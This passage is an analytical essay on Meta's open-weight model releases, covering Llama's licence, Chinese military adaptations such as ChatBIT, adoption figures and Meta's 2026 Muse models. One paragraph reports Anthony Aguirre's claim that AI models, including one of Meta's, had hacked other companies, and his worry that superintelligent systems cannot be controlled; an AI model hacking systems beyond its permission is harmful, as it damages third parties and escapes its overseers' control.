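Clegg's post of November 2024 was partly a response to this dispute. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, counted 13 uses of "open source" in it and read it as an attempt to establish Meta's version as the right one. Repeating the term does little to support Meta's case, but the company has a reasonable practical defence. Even the Open Source Initiative welcomed Meta making powerful AI easier to obtain, and the licence's limit of 700 million users affects very few companies. Most developers can download Llama, change it and build a business on it without paying, and that may be enough for a standard.

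The restriction on Europeans is harder to defend. The Open Source Initiative complained that newer Llama licences shut out people in the European Union without explanation, and a commenter on its forum pointed to a similar clause for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta was asking for a global standard, and Clegg had promised it would help America's allies, yet the licence barred many of those allies from using some of the models.

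Meyer also noted that open-source encryption software is exempt from American export controls only if its makers publish it without restrictions on redistribution. If Washington treated AI the same way, Meta's restrictions could disqualify its models from the exemption. But dropping them would also end the ban on military use, and Meta would then have to persuade the government that a model the Chinese army could legally use was in America's interest.

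### Did open release help China?

In May 2024, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla called Meta's release of Llama a "national security hazard" because it could help Chinese companies. Meta blocks access to Llama from China, but people there can get the weights from other sources. Zuckerberg accepted that Chinese rivals might benefit, but thought secrecy would hurt America more.

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report from that November, described a paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which were under the army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had trained a Llama model with 13 billion weights further on 100,000 military dialogues to create ChatBIT, which was meant for analysing intelligence and answering military questions. Reuters could not confirm the model's abilities, and the paper did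 not disclose whether anyone had put it into service.

Accounts differ on which version of Llama it was. Reuters names Llama 2 but dates its release to February 2023, when Meta released Llama 1. The CNAS commentary names Llama 1, which is more likely and was far out of date by November 2024.

Reuters wrote that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, identified the main comparison as Vicuna-13B, another adapted Llama, whose developers claimed about 90% of GPT-4's performance. So the researchers showed that extra training on military text made Llama better at military questions, such as one about the US Army Research Laboratory that Vicuna got wrong, but they did not show that ChatBIT came close to GPT-4.

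Cheung also found that researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China had used Llama 2 to choose the overall settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, while smaller AI agents made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In one simulation, the agents' scores rose by between about 25% and 31%.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. That is true, but the licence terms do little to prevent such use. Cheung called the restrictions "paper tigers", and RSIS (2025) likewise noted that Meta has trouble enforcing its military ban. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. This comparison is misleading because adapting a finished model takes far less data than building one, as DeepSeek later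 showed with R1. If anything, the small dataset shows how much of the training Meta had already done for the researchers.

Meta's best reply was that one "outdated" version of Llama hardly mattered when Chinese companies were releasing their own open models as fast as American companies were. Llama saved these researchers the cost of training a base model, and they may not have had an equally good alternative in 2023, but they did by late 2024. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, nevertheless cited the case in support of the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have stopped American companies from releasing open weights. The bill would have come too late to keep the Chinese army from obtaining a model of that quality.

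Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of global public policy, made a much broader accusation before a Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025. She testified that Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances like DeepSeek (Wynn-Williams, 2025). By her account, Facebook began briefing the Chinese Communist Party on AI in 2015 to win entry to the Chinese market, and she drew "a straight line" from those briefings to China's military use of Llama. The next day Hawley (2025), the Republican senator who chaired the subcommittee, asked Zuckerberg to testify.

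Meta's spokesman Ryan Daniels called Wynn-Williams's testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", according to Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025). He said that Zuckerberg had been public about his interest in China and that Meta did not operate its services there. Neither point addresses what she said about Llama, but she left Facebook in 2017, about six years before the first Llama, so she could be a witness to the briefings but not to Llama's effect on China. The link between the briefings and that effect is also indirect, because anyone could obtain Llama, and the Chinese researchers would have had the same model even if Facebook had never spoken to Beijing.

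Wynn-Williams (2025) went further in her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, stating that DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen 3 were both "built on" Llama. Her source was an Amazon guide to using "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models", the two small Llama-based models that DeepSeek released alongside R1. They are examples of DeepSeek improving Llama, which is the reverse of what she claimed, and they provide no evidence about Qwen 3.

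In an early 2025 essay quoted in ArnoldIT's *What Happens When Understanding Technology Is Shallow?* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, listed Meta's decision to release Llama as one of many reasons China had caught up. He wanted Congress to investigate how pivotal the release had been, and mentioned reports that DeepSeek had started by retraining Llama.

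Llama's release probably helped DeepSeek, as LeCun had acknowledged. But V3, the model R1 was built on, has a very different design from Llama and went through its own full training run, so R1 draws more on what DeepSeek's engineers learned from open research than on Llama's weights. If Meta had kept the weights private but still published PyTorch and its papers, DeepSeek would have learned most of the same lessons. The decision to release Llama was therefore probably not pivotal, though it may have saved DeepSeek some time.

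### Rejecting the race

In July 2026 Marcus argued that the United States would not win and should stop competing for supremacy, according to a Japanese summary on TechFeed. He had warned since 2023 that rivals could copy any AI company's technical advantage, so competitors would multiply and prices would fall. If he is right, an American standard would bring only a brief advantage. In his essay, Zuckerberg differs from Marcus mainly in how much he values a short lead.

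Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, objected on different grounds. Responding to Zuckerberg's essay in August 2026, he pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought that it, or anyone, could control something far more intelligent than people, and called on governments to pause advanced AI development. Aguirre did not mention China, and his concern about control applies whether an American or a Chinese company builds such a system.

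Zuckerberg's proposal to distribute superintelligence widely may protect people from one another, but it does not help if nobody can control the systems themselves. Open weights would also make a pause harder to enforce because, as the signers of the July letter admit, nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

Supporters of American open models can reply that a pause would work only if China joined it, and that the United States would otherwise fall behind. Koopman wrote that global competition had already settled whether to accelerate AI development. Such competition is a serious obstacle to Aguirre's proposal, but only as long as governments fail to agree on a pause, and Aguirre was asking them to try to reach that agreement.

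## What adoption and Meta's own releases show

Meta predicted that developers would settle on one family of open models, and it cited America's advantage as one reason to supply it. By late 2025 developers had not settled on one family, but they were downloading more Chinese open models than American ones. Meta stopped publishing its newest models, then released a large open model again in October 2026 while keeping a stronger one closed.

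### Which open models developers use

Most developers get open-weight models from Hugging Face, so its download counts are the usual measure of popularity. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers' models made up 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, narrowly ahead of American developers' models at 15.8%. About two-thirds of downloads were of models from neither group. Download counts are also a crude measure, because a server that fetches the same small model every time it restarts adds a download each time, while a company that saves one copy and serves a million customers adds only one.

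The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, also tracks derived models, which other people make by retraining published ones. It found that China overtook the United States on this measure in the summer of 2025 and then widened its lead. Derived models are better evidence of a standard than downloads, because their makers have put work into a particular model family.

The best public figures on actual use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI*, by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2025), counted the tokens that each company's open models handled in the year to November 2025. DeepSeek's handled 14.4 trillion, Alibaba's 5.6 trillion and Meta's 4.0 trillion. Chinese open models averaged 13% of all weekly traffic, and nearly 30% in some weeks, while open models from everywhere else averaged 13.7%.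 Closed models handled most of the rest. These figures leave out companies that run models on their own computers or buy directly from the developer. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably change models more often than most.

DeepSeek had three and a half times Meta's traffic within a year of releasing R1. But by late 2025 no single model accounted for more than a quarter of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, and the leaders kept changing. By October 2026, China had a strong lead, shared by several companies. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) listed the open-weight front-runners that month as Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM, but not DeepSeek.

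China's lead does not show that users prefer Chinese models. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) reports that Western open models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones with the same performance for their size, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. He doesn't quantify the difference there, and as founder of the ATOM Project he has a stake in the subject. But China could still lead in total because it had more good models to offer. By his count, without the new models that Meta and the American startup Reflection announced in October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one that month.

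If Lambert is right, Meta was correct that many users want a Western open model. But it had less reason to worry about Chinese models becoming entrenched, since users who will switch to a comparable Western model are not locked in. His view also implies that the United States lost ground mainly because its companies did not publish good enough models, and Meta was one of the few that could have.

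### Whether a model can be a standard

Developers can sometimes switch models by changing one setting. Vercel, which hosts web applications, lets them call a version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 through OpenAI's or Anthropic's interface by changing the base URL, the address where a program sends its requests. The format of those requests, which two American companies with closed models designed, is the closest thing here to a standard.

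Meta and its competitors also share the software that runs downloaded models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven such programs that work with its new model, among them vLLM and llama.cpp, on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. An improvement to one of these shared programs can make many model families cheaper to use.

Zuckerberg had expected such improvements to favour the most popular family, but judging by Meta's figures, the benefit of tuning for one model can be too small to keep most developers from choosing a better one. Meta's engineers wrote custom kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip, and these ran between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast as before. But the whole model ran only 3% faster on AMD's MI350 chip, probably because those operations took up little of the total time.

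Companies that retrain a model have more reason to keep using it. Lambert describes "countless enterprises" that want AI they control and a growing business in adapting open models for them. A hospital that has retrained a model on its own records would have to repeat the training and safety checks to switch to another model family. This could give some families lasting users, but it would not necessarily produce one standard, because different companies can choose different families.

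### Meta's releases after Llama 4

A year before his July 2025 warning about selective openness, Zuckerberg said on a podcast that a significant change in AI's abilities might make open release unsafe. Nolan also pointed to a commercial reason for keeping models closed, since competitors can copy a published model or turn it into a cheap commodity. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" because Meta did not depend on selling access to its models. Meta has since begun selling access, which weakens that argument.

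Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar AI effort, which Wang now led. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Muse Spark led on some tests of health questions and image understanding but fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out many steps on its own. Particle News reported that Wang told Bloomberg Meta had kept the model closed after early training showed elevated risks, including biological ones.

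Meta first offered Muse Spark mainly in its own apps, with private access for a few developers. It then sold the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, to developers at a fraction of its rivals' prices. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that those rivals charge $25 to $50 per million output tokens and that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue. Zuckerberg said other laboratories had "very high margins". Meta had once hoped to make AI cheaper with free models, and was now trying to do so with a closed one.

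Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model derived from Muse Spark and released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reported that Meta was resuming open releases now that its new laboratory was up and running, and that it would publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* described Meta as responding to the surging cost of running AI and companies' desire for more control over their models.

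In October Meta released its strongest closed models and its largest Muse open model within three days of each other.

| Model | Release | Weights | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Meta's apps, and a few outside developers |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open, 30 billion | Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed | Meta's own services |
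| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open, 816 billion | Meta's own licence, with commercial limits |

*Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) links Wonder to Meta's effort to earn income from subscriptions as well as advertising. Lambert ranks the Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with the leading models from OpenAI and Google. Meta therefore had a model near the top of the field when it chose which weights to publish.

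### Muse Spark Open and its licence

Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its 816 billion weights on each token, or about 5%, which is close to the proportion in DeepSeek's V3. Meta's new model accepts images as well as text and can process a million tokens at once.

Anyone with two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can run the model. Each computer can have 512 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,024. At one byte per weight, the model needs about 816 gigabytes, and producing each token requires reading about 42 gigabytes. Apple's chip reads 1,200 gigabytes a second, so two machines working in turn could produce at most about 29 tokens a second. That is enough for one programmer, but not for a business with many customers. Someone running the model this way would depend on Meta only for future versions.

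Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model, and Lambert agrees that it was, "by quite some margin". According to The Straits Times, Meta also said that the model rivalled the leading Chinese models and beat them in some cases. But Lambert places it above GLM 5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM 5.3, released in August, and Kimi K3, released in July. He estimates that the week's releases cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half.

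Some observers suspected that extra safety training had damaged the model, because it scored lower than Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had already released. Lambert thought it was more likely a version of Muse Spark 1.2, in which case the safety training had lowered its score by only one point on an index of many benchmarks. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms the version in its title. Meta already had better closed models when it released the weights.

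Meta describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Lambert's summary is more specific:

- Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse". Meta's Llama licence had a similar rule, and Lambert says almost no one follows such rules.
- A company that deploys the model and makes more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence.
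- Users must accept a list of forbidden uses.
- These conditions also cover the model's outputs and anything derived from it, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use its answers to train other models.

The revenue limit of $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, affects a great many ordinary businesses, whereas Llama's limit of 700 million users affected only a few technology giants. Lambert says the licence allows internal research and applications, so the limit matters most to companies that sell products or services built on the model. He also says that other developers of open models use similar limits to get a share of the revenue when cloud companies resell their models.

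Meta's licence terms for model outputs are awkward for the company because Zuckerberg had defended distillation only two months earlier. A developer who wanted the most freedom would still have preferred R1's MIT licence, though the difference may be small in practice. Lambert expects many people to ignore Meta's licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He also notes that licences have not so far decided which models people adopt.

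Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, suggests that the release also fits the European Union's AI Act, which exempts truly open models from some paperwork if they pose no systemic risk. This would better explain Glimmer, because the restrictions on Muse Spark Open probably disqualify it from the exemption, and regulators are more likely to see systemic risk in such a large model.

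### National advantage, competition or safety

Meta released no new open model in its main line during the sixteen months between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer. If national advantage had guided the company, it would have published strong models quickly and on simple terms, especially once Chinese models had pulled ahead. Meta had an excuse for the first twelve months, since it was rebuilding its laboratory and had no new model of its own to launch. The period from April 2026 is a fairer test, because Meta then had Muse Spark but did not release its weights.

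Zuckerberg wrote that August that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. He was objecting to government rules, and he meant both closed and open releases. But if a month matters that much, it is hard to see why Meta waited nine weeks to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after promising them.

Someone who cared about American leadership might still defend what Meta did in October by arguing that the country could keep its best models secret, to stay ahead of China, and publish good second-best ones for the rest of the world to build on. That policy is coherent, but it is closer to Sam Altman's 2024 proposal than to Zuckerberg's. Wang has kept part of the older argument. According to Kitson, he wants the centre of open-source AI to remain in the United States and would welcome Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open. That makes sense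 if Meta wants to spread an American standard, even if Chinese companies might benefit.

Meta's competitive position explains more of the record. A company in Meta's situation would sell or keep for itself whatever gives it an edge, publish older or smaller models to win over developers and push down rivals' prices, and ask for a share when other companies make money from those models. Meta did all of this in 2026. Its terms became stricter as the models became more valuable, from Apache 2.0 for Glimmer to a revenue limit for Muse Spark Open and no weights for Wonder. Fortune observed that Llama had given Meta influence over other developers while its rivals earned more by selling access. Meta's new approach lets it seek both influence and revenue from access.

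This explanation fits the original Muse Spark less well. That model trailed its rivals in coding, so publishing it would have given away little advantage, and developers might have welcomed it after Llama 4. Meta may have wanted a feature that only its own apps had, or been reluctant to help competitors just as it was catching up. Wang's account of biological risks is also plausible. A company worried about misuse would be cautious with the first model from a new laboratory, and would test later ones and train them further before releasing their weights.

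Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and says the model met the thresholds in its safety framework. Its release probably added little danger, because stronger Chinese models were already available to anyone. Releasing Wonder would be different, because it is well ahead of the open models and Meta could not withdraw it after publication. A cautious company and a purely commercial one would both keep Wonder closed, so the decision doesn't show which motive mattered more. Wang gave both security and performance as reasons for not opening Meta's most advanced technology.

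The safety explanation has two weaknesses. Revenue limits do nothing for safety, because a company with large sales is no more likely to misuse a model than a small one. And if Muse Spark was too risky to publish in April, Meta needs to explain why version 1.2 was safe enough in October. Extra training is part of the answer, but anyone with the weights can remove much of that protection by retraining the model. The full evaluation report, which Meta promised to publish soon after the release, could show whether the risk had fallen or Meta had become more willing to accept it.

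On this evidence, competition probably shaped most of Meta's choices, with safety a smaller influence. National advantage may have given Meta another reason to publish a large model in October, but it does not explain why the company held back its better ones. Meta's handling of Wonder after replacing it with a stronger model will be a clearer test. If Meta then publishes Wonder's weights without showing that the risks have changed, its main reason for keeping them closed was probably commercial.
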